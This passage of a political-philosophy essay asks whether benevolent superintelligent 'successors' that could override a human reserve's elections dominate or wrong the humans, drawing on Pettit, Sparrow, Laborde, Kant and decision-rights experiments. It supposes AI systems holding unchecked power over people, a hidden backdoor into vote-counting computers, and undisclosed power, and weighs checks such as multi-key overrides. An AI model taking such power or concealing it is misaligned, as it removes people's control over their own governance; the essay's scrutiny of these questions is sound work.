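| A hostile successor behind a barrier | No | It already wants to |

The two senses give different answers only in the third row, which is where Sparrow seems to switch from one to the other. He uses the conditional sense when he says that even a friendly AI could eat us if it wanted to. He then says that our freedom would survive if the AI *could not* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to. But such a design wouldn't change the conditional, since the machine could still eat us if it wanted to. The design preserves our freedom only if "could" has its fuller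 sense.

Pettit's wording favours the conditional sense. In his 2026 paper, you are under someone's power if they could interfere should their will turn in that direction. Pettit accepts that ignorance can remove a power, as when a man doesn't know there is a gun in his bag. But he can explain why being unable to want to use a power doesn't remove it too. The man couldn't shoot somebody just by deciding to, because he wouldn't know he had anything to shoot with, whereas the successor in the third row could use its power if it were ever able to decide to.

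There is a better argument for exempting this successor, and it relies on Pettit's distinction between interference that is possible *for* an existing agent and the mere possibility *that* a dangerous agent will come along. To imagine the giant on a rampage, we only have to imagine the same man in a different mood. To imagine the third-row successor overriding an election, we have to imagine that somebody has rebuilt it, or put another machine in its place. That looks like the arrival of a new agent. Since Pettit says that people aren't dominated by agents who might arrive, he seems to have no reason to say that this successor dominates anyone. (It would be different if the successor could rebuild itself, and might do so for some unrelated purpose without foreseeing the effect on its attitude to elections.)

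Moen discusses a definition by Christian List that points the same way. On this definition, people have republican freedom only if nobody would get away with uncontrolled interference in any "socially possible world", meaning any combination of preferences that people could have, given the regularities that govern their behaviour. Moen thinks this is impossibly demanding for human beings, because there are always some preferences on which someone would interfere. But if no successor can prefer to override the reserve, no world in which one does is socially possible. So the humans might meet a standard that no human society meets, at least in relation to the successors. However, List's examples of regularities, such as the law of supply and demand, come from human behaviour, and he might not accept a machine's psychology as another.

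Sparrow doubts whether a machine with built-in limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck answers that decent people can't want certain things either, and Pettit's account of agency gives the doubt little support. A machine could reliably pursue some goals, as that account requires, even if it couldn't have many others. The doubt also doesn't help the case against friendly AI. If the machine is an agent that can't want to interfere, it's questionable whether it has power over us, and if it isn't an agent, republicans think it can't dominate anybody. The remaining worry would be about whoever designed it and could still change the design.

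Sparrow also has more practical worries. He doubts that we could impose such limits on a superintelligence even if they are possible, and he thinks that fixing its motives would make things worse if its idea of our interests differed from ours. The second worry depends on what the designers fix. A machine that can only want to serve our interests, as it understands them, might do terrible things without being able to reconsider, but one that just can't want to override a decision made in the reserve has much less to misunderstand.

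The successors in the standard case don't belong in the third row. The chance that they will override the reserve is very small, which implies that they could come to want to, and the case doesn't include the assumption that their design rules this out. They are like the gentle giant, so republicans can still say that they dominate the humans.

### Where protection ends and goodwill begins

Pettit can't say that a motive never protects anyone, because he thinks that social norms and the wish for esteem sometimes do. In his example, a rich man leaves a poorer neighbour alone for fear that everyone will snub him. Moen explains that people expect one another to behave in a certain way, want to meet those expectations, and think better of those who conform and worse of those who don't. So the rich man is held back by a desire, just as the kindly master is. Republicans need to say why the desire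 to be well thought of protects the neighbour when kindness towards her wouldn't.

The most promising answer is that the snub comes from other people. Suppose the rich man stops caring about his neighbour. If only kindness restrained him, nothing does now. If he also valued his reputation, he still faces his friends' contempt for mistreating her, and he can't get rid of it by changing his mind about her. If he stops minding what his friends think, the police can still restrain him, and if he doesn't mind prison either, perhaps a good lock can. On this account, a motive protects you when it makes the powerful person responsive to something that somebody else controls. Goodwill gives nobody else that control. Pettit's view of officials fits this account, since he accepts that they may be virtuous but relies on the resistance that citizens would put up rather than on the officials' own moral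 commitment.

Suppose a master never harms his slave because he believes that God would send him to hell for it. If God exists, the master faces a very serious penalty in someone else's hands. If God doesn't exist, a mistaken belief restrains him and no one could carry out the penalty. If only a penalty in someone else's hands counts as protection, then the slave's freedom depends on whether God exists. That is hard to believe, because the slave is equally safe and equally powerless either way. Republicans could require that the slave, or people on his side, have some say over the penalty. But then many ordinary norms would not count as protection. A rich man may be restrained by his friends' opinions, for example, and his poorer neighbour may have no influence over those opinions.

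Successors who wanted humans to think well of them would give humans some power over them. If the successors overrode an election, the humans could despise them for it, and the successors would mind. This seems to give the humans a little protection that kindness alone wouldn't. But a doorkeeper who is fond of his prisoner also wants to be well thought of, and republican theorists deny that anyone becomes free by ingratiation. A norm must protect people differently because it applies to everyone, and people don't have to please anybody to benefit from it. For the successors' wish for approval to protect humans in the same way, humans would have to be able to give their honest opinion without needing to praise the successors in quiet years to keep them interested in praise.

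Norms among the successors themselves would protect the humans only partly. If a successor who tried to override the reserve would lose all its friends, then the humans are protected against each successor individually, but not against the successors as a whole, who keep up the norm and could let it lapse. Moen makes the same complaint about human societies. Norms change, and people whose freedom rests on them still depend on other people's wills.

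Guillery, in *Domination and enforcement*, takes this complaint further by criticizing Pettit's claim that a good state would make people freer than even the best society without one. In that society everyone is moral, so nobody interferes with anyone, which seems to support James Madison's remark that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Pettit disagrees because the weaker people would still "depend on the goodwill of others for enjoying the basic liberties", and would be safe only as long as the strong remained moral.

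Guillery replies that a republic is no better off than a society of moral people. A constitution can make it unlikely that the state will want to persecute someone, but the state could still do it if enough officials agreed. The people are supposed to prevent this by rising up and making the government back down, but that depends on the dispositions of both. A persecuted individual can do nothing unless a great many others are willing to help, and in the society of moral people, others would be just as willing to help against a powerful bully. So if the citizens' dispositions are enough to make people free in a republic, it is unclear why the moral people's dispositions aren't.

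This is a serious problem for the claim that goodwill never counts, but in both of Guillery's societies, unlike in the reserve, other people could protect someone who was threatened. He notes that nobody in the moral society could overpower everybody else at once. If the successors changed their minds, having every other human on her side wouldn't help a resident, however steady their goodwill.

Guillery also suggests that the domination worth worrying about is *asymmetrical*, which helps with a difficult example from Carter and Shnayderman. They imagine that Mark's wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife when he falls asleep. They argue that if a theory drops Pettit's condition about impunity, Mark's ability to take a nap is no more robust than a slave's ability to do things under a non-interfering master. Pettit can avoid this conclusion because Mark's wife would go to prison, so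 she couldn't stab him with impunity. But suppose that the couple move to an uninhabited island, where no one would punish her. It would be strange to say that Mark lost his freedom on arriving, since he was surely relying on his wife's affection all along. On Guillery's suggestion, nothing troubling has happened, because she has to sleep too. The successors don't have to sleep, and there is nothing the humans could do to them if they did. However, republicans who adopt Guillery's suggestion are objecting to inequality as well as to dependence on another's will, which brings them closer to Kolodny.

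### Residents who want the successors to keep their power

Goodwill might seem to count for more if the people under it were glad to have it. Suppose the residents of the open reserve vote on the successors' power every ten years. The vote has no legal effect, but after a full debate they always agree unanimously that it is good for them that the successors have this power.

*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit must either concede that domination doesn't limit your freedom when you regard it as consistent with your best interests, or accept that people can be forced to be free, which he explicitly wants to avoid. The paper traces this dilemma to his reply to Carter and Kramer. If he concedes, the unanimous residents are free, and so is any slave who sincerely thinks he is better off with a master. If he doesn't, someone who destroyed the successors' power against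 every resident's wishes would apparently be making the residents freer by force.

Pettit's natural reply is to distinguish approving of a power from controlling it. Moen recounts Pettit's example of a man who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells the friend to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. When the man asks for a drink at once, the friend refuses. The friend interferes with the man but doesn't dominate him, because the refusal follows the man's own instructions and he can have the key back tomorrow. The residents approve of the successors' power, but they gave no such instructions and can't take the power back, so it doesn't depend on their approval.

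So Pettit would probably have to say that the residents are unfree even though they don't mind, and face the charge of forcing people to be free. The charge is weaker than it sounds, because the residents could go on living exactly as they do now without the successors' power over them, just as a contented prisoner can stay in his cell after someone unlocks it. But they would lose something they valued. Anyone who took it without their consent would be interfering with them in a way they couldn't control, and so would dominate them while ending their domination by the successors. Republicans can avoid this by leaving the decision to the residents. They would then have to admit that people may sensibly choose to be less free than they could be, which isn't a large concession unless freedom is the only thing that matters.

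The example of the key is weaker than it looks, because the friend might still refuse to give it back tomorrow. The man is then relying on his friend's good faith, which is the kind of inner restraint that is supposed not to count. The arrangement is probably harmless because he has other remedies, such as complaining to their mutual friends, buying another bottle, or taking an axe to the cupboard. If the residents voted the other way after fifty years and the successors gave up their power the same afternoon, the residents would get what they asked for, but only because the successors chose to listen. If the successors had refused, the residents would have had no remedy.

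## Whether anything is left to object to without fear or flattery

Residents who vote unanimously to let the successors keep their power presumably don't worry about it, but most people who live at someone else's mercy do. They flatter the person who has power over them, keep quiet, and put off plans that he might spoil. These effects are bad whatever one thinks of unused power, and they accompany it so regularly that our dislike of the kindly master's position may really be a dislike of these effects. To find out, we have to consider a case without them and see whether any objection remains.

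### What usually goes with unused power

Sparrow expects all these effects under a friendly superintelligence. We would have a "strong incentive to pander to it", he writes, just as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. We might live in fear that our luck would run out, and we would find it harder to make plans while worrying how our superiors would respond. He thinks many women and employees will recognise this, because they have had to guess what a powerful person wanted and avoid annoying him.

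Some of these predictions depend on what the AI is like. Dogs beg because begging works, but if the successors would leave the reserve alone whether its residents praised or insulted them, a resident would gain nothing by pandering to them. Planning needn't suffer much either. Suppose she plants an orchard that will take forty years to pay off. Even if the chance of an override were 1 in 10,000 every year, there would be only a 0.4 per cent chance of one in that time, and most overrides wouldn't affect the orchard, so frost would be a greater risk. Sparrow's frightened humans therefore either don't know their AI very well or have one that is less reliable than the successors.

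Sparrow could accept this, because he treats fear and pandering mainly as signs of domination. But he also thinks the eyeball test tells us whether people *feel* dominated, and that we can infer from this whether they are, since people tend to judge their relationships accurately. Residents who felt quite relaxed would pass that version of the test but might not pass Pettit's, which doesn't depend on how people feel.

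### Reasonable fear of something unlikely

Fear of a remote danger isn't always foolish. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde (2024) discusses young men from racial minorities in the United States and France who fear that the police will arrest or even kill them, and women in London who avoid jogging at dusk. An attack on any particular evening is very unlikely. Laborde asks whether these people are unfree because they believe they are.

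Her answer depends on how secure the potential attacker's power is:

- Under *full domination*, law and custom support the powerful person whatever he decides to do, as they supported Roman masters. How likely he is to do anything makes no difference to whether others are free.
- Where there is *no domination*, the law works well, and Laborde agrees with Gädeke that a mugger who occasionally succeeds doesn't dominate anyone.
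- Under *contingent domination*, the law officially protects everyone, but local prejudice may defeat it. A violent policeman may or may not have colleagues who would cover up for him. People are then unfree in proportion to the chance that he does.

Probability therefore matters only where it is uncertain whether someone *has* the power. In such cases, Laborde thinks, the people at risk are often the best judges. The average citizen's risk is little help in estimating a particular young man's, which depends on his age, clothes and neighbourhood, and there is no obvious way to decide which group's figures apply to him (the reference class problem). His community's experience may be a better guide. Many Black parents in the United States give their children "the talk" about where to put their hands and how to speak when they meet the police. Laborde connects this advice with the memory of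 lynchings, which averaged about 70 a year under racial segregation, and with police killings of 102 unarmed Black people in 2015.

For Laborde, a belief about risk is fully warranted only if the evidence for it is not false or misleading. She says men who think feminists dominate them do not meet this standard, and notes that women may wrongly believe strangers pose a greater danger to them than domestic violence does.

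The residents of the reserve differ from the joggers in that they know the successors have the power and are uncertain only about whether the successors will ever want to use it. This is closest to full domination, where, according to Laborde, fear doesn't make people unfree but can add to their unfreedom. She compares people in this position to a lodger at permanent risk of eviction, who avoids making friends locally and keeps looking for another room. On this view, a slave who knows about his position is less free than one who doesn't.

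This takes Laborde's theory further than she does, since she defines domination as subjection to *human* power and sets aside dominators with superhuman abilities. But she allows that powerful states may dominate weaker ones without the support of laws or customs, and the successors are rather like such a state.

Her standard for warranted fear also fits the reserve quite well. If the successors had overridden three other reserves after leaving them alone for a century, parents who taught their children never to mock the successors would have good evidence for their fear. Without that history, they could only point out that an override was possible.

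### Four versions of the reserve

Suppose the chance of an override is one in a million a year, and nothing the residents do affects it. We can then vary whether they know about the successors' power and whether they are anxious. In the versions where they don't know, they either think their own parliament has the last word or have heard a true rumour about the successors that nobody has any evidence for.

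| The residents... | Republican view | Probability view | Equality view |
|---|---|---|---|
| know about the power and are anxious | Dominated, so unfree | Almost no loss of freedom | Subordinate, because they worry about the power |
| know about it and are at ease | Dominated, so unfree | Almost no loss of freedom | Not subordinate, if they aren't grateful either |
| have only heard a rumour and are anxious | Dominated, so unfree | Almost no loss of freedom | Subordinate, because it is enough to believe in the power |
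| don't know and are at ease | Dominated, so unfree | Almost no loss of freedom | Not subordinate |

The last column sets aside Kolodny's restriction to natural persons and assumes, as before, that the successors don't welcome their power.

The probability column is the same throughout because the risk is the same. Goldwater quotes Carter's claim that dominated people are less free because they are always more likely to suffer constraints, other things being equal. In the reserve, the increase is one in a million. Anxiety could still indirectly reduce the residents' freedom. If nervous residents banned a comedian's jokes about the successors, they would be interfering with him, and Carter and Kramer would count that in full. They wouldn't count it if he dropped the jokes out of nerves, since nobody would have stopped him.

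The republican column doesn't change either, although many readers will find the first version much worse than the last. Republicans can say that anxiety is an additional evil, as Laborde does. But if a reader's objection weakens as the anxiety disappears, at least part of it was an objection to anxiety.

The second version probably best isolates what remains. Its residents differ from the contented slave to whom republicans might compare them. He is usually content because he has given up hoping for something better or because he misjudges his master, whereas the residents haven't had to give up anything they wanted and are calm because they have judged the successors correctly. A republican can reply that they still depend on the successors' goodwill, even if they are right about it. That is true, but it restates the principle in dispute, and it is hard to find anything else in the residents'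 lives that supports that principle.

### Learning about it afterwards

The last version is a harder test, because the residents do not know that anyone has power over them. Pettit holds that people who discover only afterwards that they were in someone's power were not fully free at the time. Skinner may agree, although his piece for the British Academy emphasised knowledge. Laborde quotes Skinner as saying in 2008 that reflecting on servitude makes people *feel* unfree, but that "the mere fact of living in subjection to arbitrary power" is what makes them unfree. She adds that a free person who wrongly thinks herself a slave is still free.

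Suppose that after two hundred years the successors leave for another galaxy, and an archivist in the reserve finds out what they could have done to the residents. The residents will probably be disturbed. One explanation is that they have discovered a past danger, like someone who learns that she has walked across thin ice. The probability view can explain that reaction, which ought to fade once they learn that the chance of harm was one in a million a year.

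The residents may also feel deceived. If the successors had told earlier generations that nobody could overrule their parliament, they would have misrepresented the residents' options. Pettit counts this as interference, so the successors would have interfered with the residents without using their power. Even if the successors merely kept quiet, the residents might think they had a right to be told.

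To remove both explanations, suppose instead that the first generation knew all about the power and wrote it down, and that the knowledge was lost in a library fire. There was no deception and hardly any risk. The archivist can tell her neighbours only that their grandparents' elections took effect because the successors let them. Many people would find this unpleasant to learn. It is much harder to say that the power was bad for the grandparents, who were governed by the people they voted for and could vote them out again. Pettit doesn't need to say that it was, since someone can be less free without being worse off. But a loss of freedom seems fairly minor if no one noticed it and it changed nothing anyone did or suffered.

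### What people will pay to keep control

Economists have measured whether people value control for its own sake. In Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, one participant, the principal, could keep the right to make a decision or delegate it to another, the agent. The experimenters first found the terms on which the principal was indifferent between the two. Each option then amounted to a gamble, and she later stated how many points each gamble was worth to her with no decision right attached. If she valued the delegation gamble at 115 points and the control gamble at 100, she had been willing to give up 15 points to stay in charge.

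Most people valued the right beyond what it could earn them. They valued it more when more money was at stake and, surprisingly, when the agent's interests were closer to their own. The second finding should interest republicans, since it suggests that people aren't only guarding against agents who would treat them badly. But the experiment couldn't distinguish wanting to affect other people from not wanting them to affect you.

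In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel (2014) tried to separate these motives with 244 participants, who played in pairs at a laboratory in Cologne. In each of 20 rounds, one member of a pair bid between 0 and 100 points for the right to choose one of two cards. If she won, she paid a randomly drawn price no higher than her bid. If she lost, her partner chose. One card was good for her and the other bad, but her partner couldn't see which, so losing left her with an even chance of the good one. When the good card paid 75 points and the bad one 25, a bidder who didn't mind risk should have bid 25, the difference between a certain 75 and an average of 50.

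Neri and Rommeswinkel used separate lottery questions to estimate how much each bidder disliked risk. Even allowing for this, they estimated that people overbid by about 11 points on average, which is worth about 90 cents and is roughly a fifth of the difference between the good and bad payoffs.

They then varied what a winning bid bought:

- In half the rounds of the main versions, the partner earned the same whichever card the winner chose, so winning gave her no power over him. This made no significant difference to the bids.
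- In another version, the winner simply received a card that was good for her and had no choice to make. Winning only kept her partner from deciding. People overbid by about as much as before.

Neri and Rommeswinkel conclude that most people paid to stop someone else from determining what they got, not to choose or to have power. This motive fitted best for 77 per cent of bidders in the version without a choice, though the analysis included only 22. In the other versions it fitted best for 56 per cent, but there a liking for choice would have fitted just as well. They also admit that they measured the motive by comparing the card game with the lottery questions, so their measure may include the effect of anything else that differed between the two.

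Another experiment points to a different motive, self-reliance, meaning the desire to carry out one's own decision. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) adapted the design of Bartling and colleagues for participants in France and Japan. People in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance explained this to any significant degree, not the desire for power or for independence from others. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* has a result closer to this one. About 14 per cent of its participants resisted a paternalist's help even when the paternalist couldn't observe their resistance, apparently because they wanted the solution to be their own.

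The Cologne result doesn't clearly support republicans, because the partner in that game was nothing like a kindly master. He used the right whenever he got it, and players with the right chose the card that paid them most more than 98 per cent of the time. He couldn't have chosen to be kind, because he didn't know which card the bidder needed. Neri and Rommeswinkel also measure interference by how far another person's preferences determine your outcome. A master who always let his slave decide would score zero on this measure, and the successors would score very close to zero. The French and Japanese result doesn't count clearly against the successors either, since the people of the reserve make their own decisions and carry them out.

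A better test would give the partner a button that reversed the bidder's choice, and truthfully tell the bidder that people in the partner's position press it once in 1,000 rounds. If 50 points depended on the choice, she would lose an average of 0.05 points a round to the button. Some bidders could pay to disable the button, and others could pay to disable a computer fault that reversed choices equally often. If bidders paid several points to disable the button but almost nothing to disable the fault, they would be objecting to something about the partner's power besides the odds of his using it.

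### What people say about freedom

A simpler approach would be to ask people directly whether the slave of a kindly master is free. Ethics Matters' *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status* describes Nora, whose husband dotes on her and lets her do as she likes, and suggests that the most common view today is probably that she is free. It offers no survey to support this.

In *Freedom from what?*, Simmons, Rehren and colleagues (2022) studied judgments about a related kind of case from the debate over free will. Someone is ready to make a person choose a certain option but never has to, because she chooses it anyway. They found that participants who called such a person free were thinking about freedom from constraint, not about whether the outcome was inevitable. Her position is like that of the journalist whose censor would block any criticism. Anyone who calls the person in these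 cases free could hardly call the residents unfree, since the successors would have let them choose differently. But the study was about free will and responsibility, and someone might think that a slave acts of his own free will and still deny that he is a free man.

### Whether the intuition can be explained away

Even a perfect experiment wouldn't settle whether unused power takes away freedom. If people paid to disable the partner's button, we would know that they minded it, but not that it made them less free. If they didn't pay, Pettit could point out that he never relied on ordinary opinion to choose between theories of freedom. His argument about the doorkeeper would be no stronger or weaker than before.

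Experiments could be more useful in explaining where the intuition comes from. In nearly everyone's experience, powerful people use their power, or other people grovel in case they do. Anyone who has learned to dislike power in these circumstances will probably feel uneasy about the kindly master too. Stipulating that he will never act may not remove the feeling, just as people can feel frightened on a glass floor they know will hold them. If so, our unease about the successors is poor evidence that anything is wrong.

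Republicans can answer that this argument proves too much. Most broken promises hurt or disappoint somebody, so we presumably learned to disapprove of promise-breaking from cases in which it did harm. Yet many people think it wrong to break a promise to a dying man who will never find out, and they still think so after someone explains where the opinion came from. The reply is right up to a point, since an intuition can be sound in cases without its usual effects. But the promise-breaker has at least done something to the dying man, whereas the successors haven't done anything to the residents.

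## Who would be wronging whom

Republicans can call the residents unfree even though the successors have done nothing to them, but it doesn't follow that anybody wrongs them. A burglar serving a fair sentence is unfree in the ordinary sense, and few people think the court wronged him. You wrong someone only if you do something you owed it to her not to do, or fail to do something you owed her. So if someone wrongs the residents, either holding power over people is in itself a wrong, the successors are failing to do something they ought to do, or somebody else committed the wrong earlier.

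Writers on domination often don't say whether the dominator or the institutions that make domination possible are responsible for the wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dominated people typically have cause for indignation against one or the other.

### Complaints without an offender

Pettit thinks there may be no offender, only a bystander, such as the state, that could put things right. He warns against the "moralistic temptation to turn complaints into indictments" because he thinks politics should be more about understanding and rebuilding institutions than about blaming people.

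This fits Nora's marriage well, because she can direct her complaint at the lawmakers rather than at the regretful Torvald. It fits the reserve less well. Only the successors can remove or check their own power, so they are both the holders of the power and the bystanders who could put things right.

A bystander who did not cause a harm may still come to wrong the victim by failing to help. A walker who finds a hiker pinned under a branch did nothing to put him there, but he wrongs the hiker if he could easily lift the branch and walks on. Likewise, even if no one was wronging the residents when their complaint arose, the successors soon wrong them if they could easily end the residents' unfreedom and refuse.

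The comparison assumes that the residents' condition is bad enough to call for help, but the hiker is in pain and the residents are not. If being dominated without risk or fear is only a slight loss, the successors owe the residents only a little effort. Defenders of the probability view would say the successors owe almost none, since there is almost no danger to remove.

### Being wronged without being harmed

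Followers of Kant can say that the residents are wronged even if they are no worse off. In *Force and Freedom* (2009), the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein bases all of Kant's political morality on one right, to be independent of other people's choices. Valentini, in *Kant, Ripstein, and the Circle of Freedom*, quotes him explaining that you are independent if "nobody gets to tell you what purposes to pursue with your means".

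On this view, whether someone has wronged you doesn't depend on how well off you end up. In one of Ripstein's examples, Sam opens a shop next to John's and undercuts his prices. John may lose most of his income, but Sam hasn't wronged him, because John still decides what to do with his own shop. If a stranger lets himself into your flat while you are on holiday, reads in your armchair for an afternoon, and leaves everything as he found it, you lose nothing and never find out. He has still wronged you, because he used your flat for a purpose you hadn't agreed to.

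Ripstein argued in *Beyond the Harm Principle* that John Stuart Mill's principle, under which the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others, misses a familiar class of wrongs. Courts have long recognised such wrongs. *Intentionally Inflicted Physical Harms*, a casebook text, reprints a judgment about a survey of somebody else's land. The court held that marking the trees affected only the degree of the injury, because "it is the entry that constitutes the trespass."

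The example of the harmless trespass helps little with unused power, because the trespasser still entered. A locksmith who could open every door in the street within ten seconds, but never opens one without being asked, hasn't trespassed anywhere.

Ripstein does count the slave of a generous master as unfree, because the slave's decisions always need the master's authorisation. But "gets to tell you" could mean *is able to* or *is entitled to*. A master claims the entitlement, and the law backs him, while the locksmith claims no entitlement. If the claim is what wrongs the slave, successors who regard the reserve as the humans' own don't wrong anyone by being able to override it. But successors who claimed to own the land and to be kindly lending it would wrong the residents even if they never asked for it back. The court in the survey case thought that the defendant's unfounded claim to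 own the land made his wrong worse.

Valentini objects that Ripstein's argument is circular. We can't tell whether someone is using your means without first knowing which means are yours, and the right to independence was supposed to be the source of all such rights. Sam avoids wronging John only if open competition is a fair way to lose one's customers, which is a controversial claim about justice. Similarly, an override would be a trespass if the reserve belongs to the humans by right. If the successors owned the planet and granted the humans the use of part of it, an override would be more like a landlord changing the house rules. We can't work out which description is correct from the idea of independence. Valentini would rather say that everyone has a right to a certain amount of freedom, and argue separately about how much.

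### Kant's neighbour

Kant himself came much closer to saying that power can wrong people merely by being held. In a footnote to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he accepts the usual rule that I may not treat someone as an enemy unless he has actively harmed me, but only among people who live under common laws. A neighbour who shares no law with me harms me just by living next to me, "although not actively", because nothing guarantees that he will go on leaving me alone. I may therefore require him to join me under a common law or to move away.

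Kant's neighbour may be peaceful at the moment. But "refraining from hostilities does not guarantee a state of peace", he writes, and he adds that a state of war would exist even if only one side could affect the other. That describes the reserve quite well. A defender of the probability view could reply that successors who will reliably never act are no threat, and that a guarantee is worth having only if there is something to fear.

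The neighbour's wrong, though, is living outside any common law, and he can stop doing so without becoming weaker. Applied to the successors, the argument implies that they should accept laws that bind them and the residents alike, or live elsewhere. Kant also gives the residents the right to require this, but the right is of little use to them because they can't enforce it. The argument doesn't imply that having superior power is itself a wrong.

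In another note, Kant asks whether the most sublime being in the world apart from God, "a great Aeon", would be entitled to rule us. He sees no reason why I should only have to obey while the Aeon has the right to command, if we each do our duty in our own positions. So the successors' intelligence wouldn't give them authority over the residents. Kant exempts God as the only being to whom the concept of duty doesn't apply. Someone who accepts this can answer Luck's comparison between God and a friendly superintelligence, since the superintelligence would have duties to us and God would not.

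### Successors who never chose their power

Successors may have power over the reserve only because of how humans built them. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that someone can dominate others without wanting to, since we don't always choose the groups we belong to. It's hard to see how the successors could have wronged anyone when they first became able to override the reserve.

A man who buys a house and then discovers a valve in the cellar that shuts off his neighbour's water has done nothing wrong by moving in. But if he tells nobody about it, or turns away a plumber who offers to remove it for free, his neighbour can reasonably ask what he wants it for, and he will have trouble answering, even if he never touches it.

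Kant made a similar distinction between acquiring something and keeping it. He thought that no state should acquire another by inheritance, purchase or gift, but he didn't demand that rulers who had done so under the old customs give everything back at once. They could delay if haste would defeat the purpose, though not until "a nonexistent date". If the machines that could override the reserve also made its medicines, the successors might need thirty years to help the residents build their own factories. They would be doing what they owed if they had begun the work and published a timetable, but not if they had only promised to do it eventually.

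| Who might be doing wrong | What the wrong would be | What would discharge the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Successors who never chose their power and can't yet limit it | Probably nothing, unless they hide the power or claim a right to rule | Telling the residents, claiming no authority and looking for a way to limit the power |
| Successors who could limit it and don't | Refusing a limit that the residents want and that would cost little | Giving the power up, binding themselves, or dividing it so that others can check it |
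| The humans who built them | Creating an uncontrolled power over people who had no say | Getting agreement first, building in checks, or not building them |

The answer in the middle row depends on what the residents want. If they are happy for the successors to keep the power, it isn't clear that the successors owe it to them to give it up. The successors could also reasonably object to a very expensive remedy, on the grounds that they never asked for the power and that whoever gave it to them should pay.

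### The humans who built them

The makers, unlike the successors, have acted. A few thousand people might build systems that end up able to overrule eight billion others. Even if those systems were perfectly benevolent, their makers would have decided who had final authority over everyone else without asking them. Kant's reason for saying that nobody may inherit or buy a state applies here. A state is "a society of human beings", and only the state itself may dispose of it, so a king who leaves his kingdom even to a wise and gentle foreign prince gives away something that isn't his.

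The makers would also have missed the easiest time to prevent the problem. Before the successors became more powerful than everyone else, humans could have divided the successors' powers, kept some of the controls, or reconsidered the research, as Sparrow advises. Afterwards, any limit would need the successors' cooperation.

The makers might say that if they hadn't built the successors, somebody worse would have. If true, this may partly excuse them, but every rival developer can say it about the others, and it doesn't explain why the makers left out the checks. A better defence would be that there was no small group of makers. Humans might have handed over one decision after another because the machines made them better, first in logistics and medicine, then in courts and ministries, until nobody could take the decisions back. Millions of people, including many of the residents' grandparents,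 would each have contributed very little. Pettit's idea of a complaint without an offender seems to describe this history better than an accusation.

A resident born three hundred years later can't easily say that the makers left her worse off if her life is good. If they had acted differently, other people would have met and had other children, and she would never have existed. The Kantian idea may help her, since someone can wrong you without making you worse off. She could say that the makers gave away her share in governing herself, much as a child born into slavery can object to his position without claiming that he would otherwise have been better off.

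### Whether a far stronger party can bind itself

The successors might promise the residents never to override them. The promise would have some value, because breaking it would clearly wrong the residents. But Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that whoever can bind can also release, so that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound." By that reasoning, the promise would bind the successors only if someone else could hold them to it, as Ulysses's sailors did when they kept him tied to the mast.

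The successors could instead destroy their means of overriding the reserve. How much this achieves depends on how long it would take to rebuild them. If rebuilding took ten years, their power would no longer be ready for use, and they would be like the villain who left his gun at home, at least until they started rebuilding. If it took an afternoon, they would have achieved very little. Ten years' notice would also be more useful to residents who could act on it, for example by leaving or appealing to other successors.

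Pettit's advice about states suggests ways for the successors to give up part of their power. He distinguishes three dominating powers that a state may have:

- *corralling* power, to keep people inside its borders;
- *discriminatory* power, to pick on particular people without treating like cases alike;
- *discretionary* power, to impose whatever general laws it likes.

The successors could open the reserve's border, which would deal with the first if there were somewhere to go. They could also agree that any override must apply to their own settlements, which would restrain discriminatory overrides and give them a reason to hesitate. Kant thought that citizens who had to fight and pay for a war would be slow to vote for one, whereas a ruler who owned the state would lose none of his feasts and hunts by starting one. Only a share in making and contesting the rules would deal with discretionary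 power.

Pettit thinks a state probably needs to divide its authorities into separate centres of power, such as independent courts, for limits like these to hold. An override might require five keys, each held by a different group of successors. If each group has a 1 in 100 chance of wrongly agreeing to an override in any century, and the groups decide independently, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 10 billion. If they are copies of one system and always go wrong together, the chance is still 1 in 100. Even if the groups were otherwise independent, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw that made all five wrongly agree would account for almost all of the risk. Copies may also form a single agent, in which case the power would not be divided.

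Republicans would care less about these odds than about who holds the keys. A sixth key held by the residents would give them a real veto, as long as enough of the successors would stop anyone from forcing the lock. The residents would then depend on those successors, though citizens with constitutional rights depend on judges and police officers in much the same way.

A single successor with no equals can't divide its power among others unless it creates them. It could build a second, equally strong successor and instruct it to defend the reserve. That would give the residents some protection against the first, but they would then have two successors to worry about, and the two might come to an agreement. If no remedy would work, the successor isn't wronging anyone by keeping its power, on the principle that no one is obliged to do what they can't. Although the residents would be more at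 its mercy than at anyone else's, they would have less to accuse it of, but they could still blame its makers.

### Whether anyone has a duty to be weaker

It seems absurd that anyone should have a duty to give up a power that is just a personal ability. A heavyweight boxer doesn't wrong his neighbours by being able to knock them down, and nobody thinks he should let his muscles waste away. A clever person needn't become stupid to keep others safe from her schemes. If the successors could override the reserve simply by thinking of something, they could hardly give up that power without damaging their own minds.

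The objection is sound against a general duty to be weak, but the successors' power probably isn't all of this kind. Some of it may consist of things made for overriding the reserve, such as a hidden way into the computers that count its votes. The successors could remove this without losing any intelligence. Kant drew a similar line when he called for the gradual abolition of standing armies, which threaten other states by always being ready for war, but exempted citizens who train from time to time to defend their country. He was less sure about wealth, because he thought a state that hoarded money would also alarm its neighbours if they could easily tell how much it had.

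Most of the successors' tools would be like money, useful for many things, including an override. Both sides would lose a great deal if the successors had to scrap all of them. The boxer's case suggests a better remedy, since society lets him keep his strength but holds him answerable to the same courts as everybody else. But the police are stronger than he is, and nobody is stronger than the successors together. The objection therefore shows that the successors needn't become weaker, but they should still set up whatever courts and checks they can.

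Theorists worry about defining domination so broadly that it becomes unavoidable when living with other people, and so not worth complaining about. If being much cleverer than someone were enough to wrong her, most of us would wrong somebody every day.

### Whether humanity can be wronged

People who fear this future often say it would wrong *humanity*. Kolodny holds that claims belong to individuals, so any objection to a social structure must be one that some particular person has on her own behalf. He is willing to grant for the sake of argument that collectives might have claims too, but not the claim against inferiority. Kant does call the state a "moral person", and says that annexing one by inheritance or purchase treats it as a mere thing. But he was describing a people with its own constitution. The reserve has one, whereas humanity as a whole has never had a government or constitution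 that anyone could take away.

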